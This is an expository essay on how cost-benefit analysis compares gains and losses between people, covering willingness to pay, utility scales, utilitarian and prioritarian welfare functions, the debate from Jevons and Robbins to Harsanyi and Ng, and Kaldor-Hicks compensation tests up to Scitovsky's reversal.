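# Comparing Gains and Losses Between People in Cost-Benefit Analysis

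## What cost-benefit analysis adds up, and where people are compared

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a public policy by adding up the gains and losses to everyone it affects, usually in money, and checking whether the total is positive. Governments apply it to roads, safety standards, pollution limits and many other decisions. UK officials who propose significant public spending must follow the government's *Green Book* (2026), a manual that recommends cost-benefit analysis for comparing shortlisted options. Most policies help some people and hurt others, so the total sets one person's gain against another person's loss. Moral philosophers study whether there is a sound basis for doing this, as do economists who work in welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies and social arrangements.

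### From effects to pounds

A policy can have very different kinds of effects, such as shorter journeys, cleaner air, more expensive food and lost wages. To add them up, an analyst needs a common unit. The usual one is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. For someone the policy makes worse off, the counterpart is willingness to accept, the least money that would make up for the loss. A household that would pay up to £50 for a quieter street enters the sum as +£50, and one that would need at least £30 to put up with the diverted traffic enters as −£30.

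Economists define this figure in two slightly different ways. The equivalent variation is the change in a person's present income that she would find as good or as bad as the policy. The compensating variation is the amount that could be taken from her once the policy is in place to leave her as well off as she was before it. Adler (2013), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, prefers the equivalent variation, because totals built on compensating variations can rank one policy below another that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Many analysts still use compensating variations as a rough substitute.

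Analysts rarely ask each person what they would pay. The UK government tells them to start from market prices, excluding taxes and subsidies. Where a good has no market, they infer its value from what people do, such as how much more they pay for houses near green space, or how much time and money they spend to reach a park with free entry. Economists call this revealed preference. Analysts fall back on surveys that ask people what they would pay, known as stated preference, when they lack good evidence from behaviour, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

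Then comes the addition. The economist Harberger (2008), in *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, traces the whole method to three postulates: value benefits at what buyers would pay, value costs at what suppliers would need, and add the results together regardless of whose they are. The last of these, which he calls "adding up", has drawn most of the controversy. Its effect is easiest to see with transfers such as taxes, grants and fines. The payer loses exactly what the recipient gains, so a policy that took £1,000 from a cleaner, gave it to a banker and changed nothing else would score zero. So would the reverse. (The UK government does require analysts to show transfers in a separate account of who ends up better or worse off.)

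How much people would pay also depends on how much money they have. In Adler's example, richer households value a pollution rule highly, while poorer households would rather have kept the money they lose through the higher prices or lower wages it causes. If the richer group's gain, measured in money, is larger than the poorer group's loss, the rule passes, and nobody has to compensate the losers.

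### A policy with three income groups

The example below is a hypothetical policy that affects three equally large groups of households. The figures are the money equivalents of all its effects on them.

| Household income | Gain or loss per household |
|---|---|
| £20,000 | −£30 |
| £40,000 (the median) | +£20 |
| £80,000 | +£110 |
| **Total for one household from each group** | **+£100** |

With a million households in each group, the net gain is £100 million, so the policy passes. Two thirds of households gain, but the richest third receives £110 of every £130 gained, and only the poorest third loses. As a share of income, the poorest households' loss is close to the richest households' gain. The £30 loss is 0.15% of £20,000, and the £110 gain is about 0.14% of £80,000.

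The arithmetic shows that more pounds are gained than lost. To conclude that society is better off, one must assume much more, including that each figure tracks the welfare of its household. This requires that people generally prefer what is good for them. Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, observes that economists commonly assume this and that it plainly fails for people who are misinformed or addicted.

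Even if it holds here, a pound must still stand for roughly the same amount of welfare in every home. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the welfare that one pound brings to a household on £20,000, £40,000 and £80,000. The change in total welfare is then −30*a* + 20*b* + 110*c*. If *a*, *b* and *c* are equal, the plain total has the right sign. If a pound matters more to the poorest household than to the richest, the sum shrinks, and plausible values can make it positive or negative. Even a positive sum settles the matter only if total welfare is all that counts, regardless of who enjoys it.

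Adding pounds is therefore already a way of comparing people. Hammitt describes money as a standard that the analyst chooses, and he shows that the choice can decide the result even when everyone's preferences stay the same. In his example, each person bears the same cost under either of two policies. The first gives extra years of life to a poorer group, and the second gives fewer extra years to a richer group, whose members would pay more for each year. The second policy can come out ahead when the analyst values everything in money. The first always comes out ahead when the analyst uses years of life instead, converting each person's costs into years at the rate that person would accept.

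### What a utility number records

Economists represent a person's welfare by a number called utility. How much that number means depends on how they arrived at it.

Ordinal utility records only which option a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers that decrease in that order represent her preferences, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 900, 2 and 1. The gaps between the numbers carry no information, so it makes no sense to ask whether moving from Amsterdam to Bangkok would please her more than moving from Bangkok to Cardiff.

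Cardinal utility answers that question, and the standard way to construct it uses gambles. Offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she has no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. (The inference assumes that people judge a lottery by the average utility of its prizes, with each prize counted in proportion to its probability.)

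A second traveller might have the same ranking and the same break-even odds, and so get identical numbers, even if a week in Cardiff does less for him than for her. She may be longing for it, while he merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. The analyst set the zero and the unit of each scale separately, so he can use the numbers to compare options for one traveller, but not to compare one traveller's gains with the other's. Harberger therefore treats utility that is comparable between people as a further level beyond cardinal utility. Giving different people's pounds different weights requires this further level, though he points out that much of economic theory does not.

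Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the marginal utility of income, the extra welfare a person gets from one more unit of income. Economists generally assume that it falls as income rises. The UK government says, for example, that an additional £1,000 is more valuable to a low-income household than to a high-income one. Harberger reckons that if any 100 people were asked whether an extra dollar would do more good for a poor person or a rich one, nearly all would choose the poor person without hesitating.

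The claim that an extra pound does less for *me* as I get richer is about one person, and cardinal utility is enough to state it. It is a separate claim, about two people, that an extra pound does less for a rich stranger than for a poor one. This follows from the first claim only if the two people's utilities depend on income in the same way and are measured on the same scale. Harberger notes that economists writing on optimal income tax simply assume that everybody has the same utility function.

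### Comparing levels and comparing gains

One way to compare people is by their levels of welfare, or how well off each of them is. Another is by gains, or differences, which means comparing how much a change would affect each person's welfare. Neither ranking determines the other. A man in constant pain may be worse off than his healthy neighbour and still get less out of a concert ticket. In the three-group example, almost anyone would agree that the household on £20,000 is worse off than the one on £80,000, but that doesn't establish whether the poorer household would lose more welfare from losing £30 than the richer one would gain from an extra £110.

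The two comparisons also require different information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out formally. Comparing gains requires only that everyone's utility be measured in the same unit; the zero points may differ from person to person. To compare levels, we need a common ranking of positions from the worst life to the best, but the distances between positions need not mean anything.

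### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function, usually written W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), is a formula that ranks outcomes for a society based on the welfare of each member. Adler explains it with three people and two outcomes, x and y. Moving from x to y would raise Jim's utility from 10 to 11, lower Sue's from 30 to 25, and leave Laura's at 40.

The utilitarian function adds up each person's utility. The total is 80 for outcome x and 76 for outcome y, so the function ranks x as better. Jim's being the worst off of the three doesn't affect the ranking, because a unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it.

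Prioritarians disagree on that point. Richard Arneson's *Prioritarianism* (2022) describes the core of their view as the claim that the same improvement matters more, morally, when it goes to someone who would otherwise be worse off. A prioritarian function therefore transforms each person's utility before adding, so that extra units count for less the better off the person already is. In the version economists use most, a utility of *u* enters the sum as u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or as the logarithm of *u* when γ = 1. The number γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority, and γ = 0 gives the utilitarian formula.

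At γ = 1, Jim's gain is worth about 0.095 and Sue's loss about 0.182, so x still ranks higher. At γ = 2, his gain is worth 0.0091 and her loss 0.0067, so y ranks higher. The ranking changes at a γ a little above 1.6. Laura's position doesn't affect the ranking, because both functions are sums with a separate term for each person. The analyst can therefore ignore everyone a policy leaves unaffected, which is very convenient in practice.

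Both functions depend on comparisons between people. Adler shows this by multiplying Jim's utilities by 20 and Sue's by 2, which leaves the order and relative strength of each person's own preferences unchanged. Jim now goes from 200 to 220 and Sue from 60 to 50, so their combined utility rises by 10 instead of falling by 4, and the utilitarian ranking reverses. The sum has no meaning without some reason to prefer one pair of scales to the other.

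A common scale protects the utilitarian from this, but not every prioritarian. If we multiply everybody's utility by 10 and subtract 98, Jim has 2 in outcome x and 12 in y, while Sue has 202 in x and 152 in y. The utilitarian still prefers x. The prioritarian with γ = 1 preferred x before but now prefers y, because Sue's utility in x has risen from three times Jim's to 101 times. This kind of prioritarian function requires a meaningful zero point as well as a shared unit.

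A utilitarian and a prioritarian may both favour the poor, for reasons that are easy to confuse. The utilitarian wants an extra pound to go to the poorer household because she believes it will produce more welfare there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* attributes this kind of aversion to unequal incomes to an empirical fact, how quickly marginal utility falls as income grows, and contrasts it with a principled aversion to inequality. The prioritarian may accept the same fact and then give the poorer household's welfare additional weight. Since the usual formulas for falling marginal utility and moral priority have the same shape, a single exponent can seem to represent both. Adler uses a separate exponent for each. The first describes how people feel about gambles over their own consumption, and research can estimate it. The second expresses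 the decision-maker's moral view, and Adler finds it puzzling how she could learn what that view is from a survey or an experiment.

### Three questions behind one total

In the three-group example, the figure of +£100 combines questions that need different kinds of answer. One is whether welfare can be compared between people at all, that is, whether there is any truth about how much welfare a household on £20,000 loses relative to what a household on £80,000 gains. The economist Lionel Robbins classed such comparisons as value judgements. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, defend comparisons of both levels and differences, partly because utilitarian and prioritarian functions cannot work without them and partly because they see such comparisons as common sense.

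Even if welfare can be compared between people, the analyst still has to measure it. This means finding a scale that covers all three households and estimating how much less a pound is worth to a household at £80,000 than to one at £20,000. Two people who both believe welfare is comparable can give very different answers.

Whose gains ought to count for more is a moral question, and even perfect measurement of welfare would not settle it. Suppose everyone agreed that the £30 loss lowers the poorest household's welfare by exactly as much as the £110 gain raises the richest household's. A utilitarian would say that these two changes cancel out, so the middle household's £20 gain is enough to justify the policy. A prioritarian would give the poorest household's loss more weight than the richest household's gain, and might therefore reject the policy.

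## Whether one person's gain can be measured against another's

Economists in the early twentieth century argued that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, provided it doesn't appreciably reduce production. They reasoned that an extra pound is worth less to a person the more income she has, and is therefore worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, set out this argument to attack it. By his account, the great majority of English economists took its conclusion as an axiom. He objected to inferring the second claim from the first, because the first is about one person and the second compares two.

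His objection applies to both sides of a policy dispute. If he is right, a critic in the example with three income groups could not say that the poorest household's £30 loss matters more than the richest household's £110 gain. A supporter also could not say that the £100 surplus makes society better off, because that claim also requires comparing gains and losses between households.

### Jevons and the gulf between minds

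This doubt predates Robbins. Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, once wrote that adding up different people's happiness was like adding 20 apples to 20 pears. Binmore (2009) opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with this remark.

The classic argument that one person's gain can't be measured against another's comes from Jevons (1871), in *The Theory of Political Economy*, which helped bring marginal utility into economics. Jevons compared the mind to a balance that weighs one pleasure against another. Someone who stops buying tea has found the point at which a little more tea would please her no more than the money it costs. She doesn't need a unit of pleasure to find that point, because she compares the two pleasures directly. But nobody can directly compare her pleasure with someone else's. Jevons wrote that, for all anyone knows, one mind might be a thousand times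 as sensitive as another, and if it were more sensitive to everything in the same ratio, nobody could ever discover the difference.

To see why, suppose that every pleasure and pain Ann feels is a thousand times as strong as Ben's. Tea pleases her a thousand times as much as it pleases him, but so does everything else she could buy with the money, and an extra hour of tiring work hurts her a thousand times as much. So if they have the same tastes and wages, Ann buys as much tea as Ben and works the same hours.

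This was not a problem for Jevons's theory of prices, which doesn't involve comparing one person's feelings with another's. Yet a few pages later he accepts without hesitation the utilitarian theory of morals, which judges actions by their effect on the happiness of mankind. That standard seems to require adding up happiness across people, which he thought nobody could do.

### What choices leave open

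Economists now make a more general point with a little mathematics. Suppose a function *u* assigns a higher number to whatever a person would choose over something else. Let *f* be any increasing function. Then *f*(*u*) puts all her options in the same order, so it describes her choices just as well. Here are four ways to represent someone who always prefers more income, *y*, to less:

| Utility function | Gain from £20,000 to £40,000 | Gain from £40,000 to £80,000 |
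|---|---|---|
| *y* | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| √*y* | 58.6 | 82.8 |
| ln *y* | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −100,000/*y* | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The step up from £40,000 is larger than the step up from £20,000 on the first two lines, equal to it on the third, and half its size on the last. Her preference for more money fits all four lines, so an analyst who knows only that preference can't say which step does her more good.

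Marginal utility also depends on the scale. If *u*′(*y*) is the extra utility of a pound on the original scale, then on the new scale it is *f*′(*u*) × *u*′(*y*). The multiplier *f*′(*u*) must be positive but can otherwise vary with *u*, so the same choices are consistent with the utility of an extra pound falling, staying level or rising as income grows.

Multiplying a household's utility function by a positive constant does not change its willingness to pay. The amount it would pay for a slightly quieter street depends on the ratio of the marginal utility of quiet to the marginal utility of money, and the multiplier cancels out because it appears in both. An analyst can therefore find out what a household would pay for something without learning how much welfare a pound brings it.

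Choices between gambles leave only functions of the form *a* + *bu*, with *b* positive. As with the two travellers, each person's unit, *b*, remains free. In the example with three income groups, suppose everyone's choices between gambles fit a logarithmic function of income. Each household's utility is then *k* ln *y*, where *k* is a personal scale that none of its choices can show, and an extra pound is worth *k*/*y*. For one household from each group, the change in total utility is approximately

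(−120*k*₁ + 40*k*₂ + 110*k*₃) / 80,000

where *k*₁ belongs to the poorest household and *k*₃ to the richest. If the three scales are equal, the policy passes. If the poorest household's scale is more than 25% larger than the other two, it fails. No household would buy, sell or gamble any differently in the two cases.

### Robbins's missing test

Robbins argues that observation can settle a disagreement about one person's preferences but not about how two people's satisfactions compare. If two people disagree about whether a man, A, prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask him or, if they distrust his introspection, confront him with the prices and watch what he does. If they disagree about how A's satisfaction from £1,000 a year compares with B's from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because each man may insist that he gets more from his last pound than the other does. Robbins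 says that a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and neither man can look into the other's mind.

Economists can explain trade without settling whether one person's gain can be measured against another's. They need to know that a customer would rather have a loaf than sixpence and that the baker would rather have the sixpence, but not which of them gains more from the sale.

Robbins then imagines a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior one. We could laugh at him or call his valuation hateful, but we could not show that he was wrong. In 1938 Robbins told this as a story about an official in India explaining Bentham's ideas to a Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he saw no way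 to refute him by the methods that settle other questions.

On this view, the belief that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes is a convention, like treating them as equally responsible for their actions in law. Robbins was happy to adopt it and disliked only hearing it presented as science. He wrote that he felt indignant when told he was exactly as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour.

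### Rothbard's stricter rule

Murray Rothbard, an American economist of the Austrian school, thought Robbins had conceded too much. Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, allows economists to use only "demonstrated preference", the preferences people show in actual choices. A man who spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to the cinema shows that he ranked the concert higher at that moment, but not how much higher or how he will rank them next week. Rothbard rejects questionnaires because people may lie and because they value things differently when nothing is at stake. He also rejects using gambles to measure utility, arguing that numerical probabilities apply to members of large uniform classes, such as lottery tickets, whereas most human decisions concern events that happen once.

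Rothbard tests the rule on a puzzle raised by Robbins. Robbins felt sure that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein by far less than he preferred the Holbein to a Munnings, which looks like a comparison of amounts. Rothbard answers that such a feeling is a matter for psychology. If a buyer would pay $10,000 for the Rembrandt, $8,000 for the Holbein and $20 for the Munnings, he argues, those sums and the paintings can be placed in a single ranking without any quantity of utility.

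Rothbard concludes that nobody may even assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He argues that satisfaction has no unit, so the word "equal" has no meaning here, and that an ethical assumption must mean something before anyone can adopt it. Fegley and Israel (2024) defend this approach in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, arguing that recent critics have misunderstood demonstrated preference and that Rothbard's framework remains intact.

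### No fact, no evidence, or a value judgement

Readers often take these three writers to be making the same objection, but their claims differ.

Rothbard holds that it is meaningless to ask how Ann's gain compares in size with Ben's loss, so there is no fact to find. Jevons's objection is that we lack evidence for the comparison. On his view, Ann's mind may be a thousand times as susceptible as Ben's, which implies that there is a fact about how the two compare, even if nobody can discover it. Robbins also starts with the lack of evidence, but he argues that because no test could settle the matter, the comparison contains "an element of conventional valuation" and is therefore normative, a judgement of value.

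The claims don't support one another, and some conflict. If there is no fact about how two people's gains compare, there is nothing to lack evidence about. If there is a fact but it is hidden, a view about it is a guess rather than a value judgement, however poor the grounds for it.

Ng (1997) argues in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* that comparisons of welfare between people are "subjective judgements of fact". Two people could agree that a policy would help one man more than it would hurt another and still disagree about whether to adopt it, since someone who wished to minimise total welfare would oppose it for that very reason. The "ought" comes from the further premise that society should aim for more welfare. Robbins makes much the same distinction two pages after his story about castes. He says that even if economists could show that a policy raised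 "social utility", it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out, which implies that the finding itself would not be an "ought".

Mongin (2018) sees a similar gap in the larger argument for keeping economics separate from ethics. Robbins relied on scientific neutrality and on Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", but Mongin argues that both are essentially unrelated to so strong a conclusion.

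Moral judgements can still influence which numbers an analyst uses. If she has no evidence about the three values of *k*, she must assume some numbers to get a total, and the wrong ones will lose somebody money or harm their health. She may well have moral reasons for assuming equality rather than the Brahmin's ratio of ten to one. Her *decision to rely on* that assumption would then be partly a value judgement, but this doesn't settle whether the assumption is true.

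### Comparisons in daily life

People compare one another's welfare all the time. Parents decide which child needs the last of the food on a long walk, and a man with a spare concert ticket gives it to the friend who will enjoy it more. The economist Ian Little argued in 1950 that these are ordinary judgements of fact, which people base on how others look, speak and behave.

Robbins knew that people make these comparisons daily, but he noted that they make them differently in different times and places, and took this as evidence that the comparisons follow conventions. That inference is weak, because people in different times and places have also disagreed about what causes disease, which is a matter of fact.

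Everyday judgments provide a stronger objection to the claim that there is no fact about how one person's gain compares with another's. Ng asks readers to rank their present situation, the same situation plus an ant bite, and being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. Anyone who believes only in rankings must refuse to say that the step from the ant bite to the acid is bigger than the step from the present situation to the ant bite. Ng finds it incredible that anyone could believe this. Similarly, if there is no fact about how two people's suffering compares, it is neither true nor false that a stranger in the acid suffers more than someone else suffers from an ant bite. To accept this, one would have to be very confident that a comparison has no meaning without a unit.

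That premise is doubtful, since two sticks held side by side can be equal in length even if nobody has invented the ruler. Jevons made the same point in defending his own theory, writing that people use units to make comparison easier and can do without them when they can compare two quantities directly. Rothbard could reply that nobody can hold two minds side by side. That is true, but it concerns the evidence for a comparison rather than its meaning. He would also need to explain why a statement must be testable in this way to be meaningful, because he spent much of his own paper attacking economists who dismiss untestable statements as meaningless.

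The everyday examples are a good answer to Rothbard in extreme cases, but they don't help with Robbins's two men with incomes of £1,000 and £2,000, where observers' hunches differ.

### Harsanyi's similarity postulate

John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, thought people make such judgements by imagining themselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes, education, background, temperament, income and health, and asking how much satisfaction they would get from each alternative. The procedure can go wrong, as when a man who hates seafood judges a fish-lover's dinner by his own tastes. But Harsanyi thought people could make reasonably good estimates with enough information and effort.

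The method depends on an assumption that Harsanyi called the similarity postulate. It holds that, once we allow for known differences between two people, such as taste and upbringing, it is reasonable to assume that their basic psychological reactions to a given situation will be much the same. Harsanyi admitted that no observation could test this directly, because nobody has access to another person's feelings. But he denied that this made comparisons between people different from other empirical knowledge. Infinitely many theories fit any set of facts, and scientists choose among them by preferring those that are simpler, more economical and less arbitrary. If two people behave alike, or if known causes explain how they differ, he thought it arbitrary to suppose a further difference that nobody could observe.

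This works fairly well against the Brahmin. He proposes a hidden factor of ten between two groups of people, and nothing anyone has observed requires it. We have no more reason to believe him than someone who says the factor of ten runs the other way, although no failed prediction has refuted him.

Smaller differences are harder to deal with. In the example with three income groups, the verdict changes if the poorest household's scale is 25% larger than the others, and two people whose reactions are "much the same" could easily differ by that much. When a policy affects millions of households, individual differences tend to average out, so the concern is whether the average scale differs between income groups. Jevons, writing about the demand for goods such as sugar, observed that questions nobody can settle for one individual may have exact answers for "great masses and wide averages". But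 averaging doesn't remove differences that are correlated with income. If the people who get most out of money also work hardest to obtain it, the richest group will have the largest scale, and assuming equal scales will overstate the poor's losses relative to those of the rich.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a model that ranks some pairs of people's states and leaves others unranked. An analyst could then say with confidence that a starving man gains more from a meal than a well-fed man does, but decline to judge a difference of 25%.

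### Must the sceptic doubt other minds?

Some critics argue that anyone who rejects comparisons between people on Robbins's grounds should also doubt that other people feel anything. *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (Independent Indian, 2021) calls his scepticism "a species of solipsism", the belief that one can be sure only of one's own mind.

Harsanyi developed the argument by imagining a world in which one person is conscious and everyone else is a robot that behaves exactly as people do. To the conscious person it would look just like the actual world, so observation can't rule it out. People reject it on the basis of the similarity postulate, because it would be absurd to suppose such a large hidden difference between beings who are otherwise so alike. Harsanyi thought it illogical to rely on the postulate to conclude that other people enjoy their dinners, but reject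 it when judging roughly *how much* they enjoy them.

A sceptic can reply that a baker's pain helps explain why he pulls his hand away from a hot oven, but that supposing all his feelings are ten times stronger explains nothing more, because he would still pull his hand away. We can therefore have good reason to believe that the baker feels pain without having any reason to believe that it has a particular strength.

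Harsanyi would reply that a sensible theory leaves out a factor that explains nothing, and in everyday cases that seems right. But leaving the factor out settles the matter only if everyone agrees on what "no difference" means. One could treat Ann and Ben as alike by giving the same two numbers to the best and worst lives each can imagine, or by giving the same number to what each feels on touching a hot oven. If Ann can imagine far better lives than Ben can, the two methods give different results. The charge of solipsism therefore succeeds against someone who claims to have *no* evidence about other people's welfare, but it doesn't settle which scale an analyst should use.

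### Ng's case for measurable happiness

Ng makes a stronger claim. He accepts that choices alone yield only a ranking, and that economists need nothing more to explain demand. But he thinks that rejecting cardinal utility everywhere for that reason is like telling him to shave off his moustache because he doesn't need it for eating. He argues that questions about the distribution of income or the risk of death require knowing how much utility people gain or lose.

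He takes the amounts to be amounts of happiness, by which he means enjoyment minus suffering. He wants money for the sake of happiness and happiness for its own sake, so "twice as much happiness" has a plain meaning for him. So does zero happiness, which is when he is neither enjoying himself nor suffering. He admits that he often can't tell how strongly he prefers one thing to another. But he may also be unable to tell which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, and volume is still measurable.

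Ng argues that those who think comparison is impossible even in principle are relying on the idea of a soul. He takes the theory of evolution and experiments on people with split brains, where the connection between the two halves has been cut, as evidence that minds have a biological basis. If so, a difference between Ann's happiness and Ben's must rest on some difference between their brains, which other people could in principle find. This only partly answers Robbins's remark about blood. Before a scientist can read happiness off a brain scan, someone has to establish what activity in Ann's brain and what activity in Ben's go with the same amount of happiness. Rothbard similarly objected that thermometers measure the expansion of mercury, and that two people at the same temperature may not feel equally warm.

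Ng's own method starts from the fact that people can't notice very small differences. Someone who likes two spoons of sugar in her coffee can't taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999. Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness that each person can notice as a common unit for everyone. The economist Francis Edgeworth had proposed this in 1881 as a first principle that nobody could prove. Ng derives it from the rule that society is better off if a change makes at least half the population noticeably better off and nobody else noticeably worse off.

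Four people are enough to show how the derivation works. By Ng's rule, and assuming that social welfare changes smoothly, society is no better or worse off if two people move up by a step just too small to notice and the other two move down by such a step. First, Ann and Ben move up while Cat and Dan move down. Then Ann and Cat move up while Ben and Dan move down. Ben and Cat are back where they started, Ann is two steps up, Dan is two steps down, and society is as well off as before. Since the same holds for any two people, a step must count equally for everyone.

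If the Brahmin really is ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable, Ng's method implies that he should be able to notice about ten times as many steps between misery and bliss, and a psychologist could test whether he does. To that extent, Ng supplies the kind of test that Robbins thought impossible. But counting steps doesn't show that one person's step contains as much happiness as another's. That result comes from Ng's rule about what is better for society, which is a moral premise. A sceptic who thinks that every comparison is a value judgement will say that Ng's method still depends on one. Ng says that the method needs to become more reliable, and that measuring and comparing utility is far harder in practice than observing preferences.

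### Reasoning about comparisons as norms

One can also accept that comparisons are value judgements and still make them, as Robbins did. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he described how he had come to his views and called the practical implications of his differences with Harrod very slender.

Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes Robbins's comment at length to correct the belief that he wanted to ban comparisons between people. Robbins called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and said that, in most cases, he found political calculations that did not treat people as equals "morally revolting". He asked only that economists who say social welfare has increased state their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later argued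 against Robbins that a democratic public could agree that $1,000 matters more to a hungry person than to Bill Gates, even if science can't measure the difference, but Mises Wire points out that Robbins believed roughly the same thing.

The economist Peter Hammond developed this approach further, treating comparisons of utility as ethical norms that get their content from the choices they support. People can reason about such norms and point out inconsistencies in each other's judgements. Suppose an official rejects the policy with three income groups because it hurts the poorest. She counts a pound to the middle household as worth two pounds to the richest. The gains are then equivalent to £150 for the richest household (2 × £20 + £110), so the £30 loss outweighs them only if she counts a pound to the poorest household as worth more than five to the richest. In that case she should also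 favour a programme that takes £5 from the richest household to give £1 to the poorest, with the other £4 lost, unless she has some other objection to it. If she finds that programme absurd, she has to revise one of her judgements. Robbins had offered a different kind of argument in 1932, saying that modern societies which assume anything other than equal capacity are inherently unstable.

Treating comparisons as norms removes the need for a hidden quantity of satisfaction, so neither Jevons's doubt nor most of Rothbard's argument applies. Rothbard's complaint about the words "equal capacity" still applies to Robbins's wording, but an official can avoid those words by stating directly how many pounds to one household should count as much as a pound to another. The Brahmin is still a problem, because he may be perfectly consistent. People who treat comparisons as norms can call his unjust,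 as most would, but they can't tell him that he is mistaken about untouchables, whereas someone who accepts the similarity postulate can tell him that he probably is.

An analyst could use the same weights and get the same total on either view, but she would have to describe the result differently. If she accepts Harsanyi's or Ng's view, she can report that the policy probably raises welfare and give her evidence. If she accepts Robbins's view, she can report only that it does so under an assumption about people's equality, which she has chosen to make and readers are free to reject.

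## Doing without comparisons: compensation tests and unweighted totals

Economists have tried to judge policies without comparing gains and losses between people, because such comparisons rest on disputed assumptions. They start from a rule named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An analyst needs to know only which situation each person prefers to apply this rule, so ordinal utility is enough.

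However, the rule hardly ever settles whether a policy is an improvement. The policy with three income groups fails the rule because the poorest households lose £30, but cancelling it also fails because that would hurt the other two groups. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, explained that such cases are normal because almost any change in economic policy moves prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. The rule also can't rank the many situations in which nobody could be made better off without hurting someone else. These differ in how they divide wealth, and in some of them one household owns nearly everything.

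### Compensation on paper

The economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round this in 1939, using the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846 as his example. Repeal let in foreign grain, so bread became cheaper and landlords lost income. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod had argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everybody affected as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied that economists didn't need this comparison. They had only to show that the rest of the community could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off. He thought it was a political question whether the landlords should actually get the money.

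Hicks adopted the same test a few months later. He compared judging an economy's efficiency to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. One could average the readings, but an average requires weights, and he saw no reason to choose one set over another. Kaldor's test seemed to avoid averaging.

The policy with three income groups passes the compensation test. If each of the richest households gave £31 to one of the poorest, the poorest would gain £1 each, the middle group £20 and the richest £79, so nobody would lose. The calculation doesn't use any scale of welfare.

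But the test adds little if the richest households do pay, because the Pareto rule would then approve the policy and the payment together. If they don't pay, the poorest households are still £30 worse off, even though they could have been compensated, and anyone who says that society has gained is judging that their loss matters less than the other households' gains. Some writers credit Pareto with an early version of the test, but Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that in 1894 he held that compensation should count only if it is paid.

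### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can also contradict itself. Suppose Ann and Ben consume only food and fuel. Ann would give up three units of food for one of fuel, so we can score her bundles as units of food plus three times units of fuel. Ben's tastes are the reverse, so we score his as units of fuel plus three times units of food. The scores rank each person's own bundles, and we never compare Ann's scores with Ben's.

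| | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State S | 2 food | 1 fuel | 2 | 1 |
| State T | 1 food | 2 fuel | 1 | 2 |
| T's goods, shared differently | 1 fuel | 1 food, 1 fuel | 3 | 4 |
| S's goods, shared differently | 1 food, 1 fuel | 1 food | 4 | 3 |

Moving from S to T helps Ben, whose score rises from 1 to 2, and hurts Ann, whose score falls from 2 to 1. The move passes the compensation test because the goods available in T could be shared so that Ann scores 3 and Ben scores 4, both higher than in S. The move back to S also passes, because the goods available in S could be shared so that Ann scores 4 and Ben scores 3, both higher than in T. By this test, each state is therefore better than the other.

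The contradiction can arise even when Ann and Ben have no trades left that would benefit them both. In the example above they did have such trades, whatever the policy, because in both states each held the goods they cared less about, and a defender might blame the contradiction on that. Suppose instead that in S Ann has 3 food and 2 fuel and Ben has 1 food, for scores of 9 and 3. In T, Ann has 1 fuel and Ben has 2 food and 3 fuel, for scores of 3 and 9. Giving Ann all the fuel and Ben all the food produces scores of 12 and 6 with T's goods, which is better than S for both, and 6 and 12 with S's goods, which is better than T for both. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Scitovsky's own example also used two states in which no mutually beneficial trades were left.

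The reversal arises because T has more fuel and S has more food, and which stock of goods is better depends on who is richer. Ann is richer in S and wants extra fuel, while Ben is richer in T and wants extra food.

Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail. This removes the contradiction, but the result then depends on how people happen to share the goods. In the second example, T does not pass the stricter test against S. But if the same goods produced in T are shared differently, so that Ann scores 12 and Ben 6, they do pass, because no division of S's goods could leave both of them better off than that.

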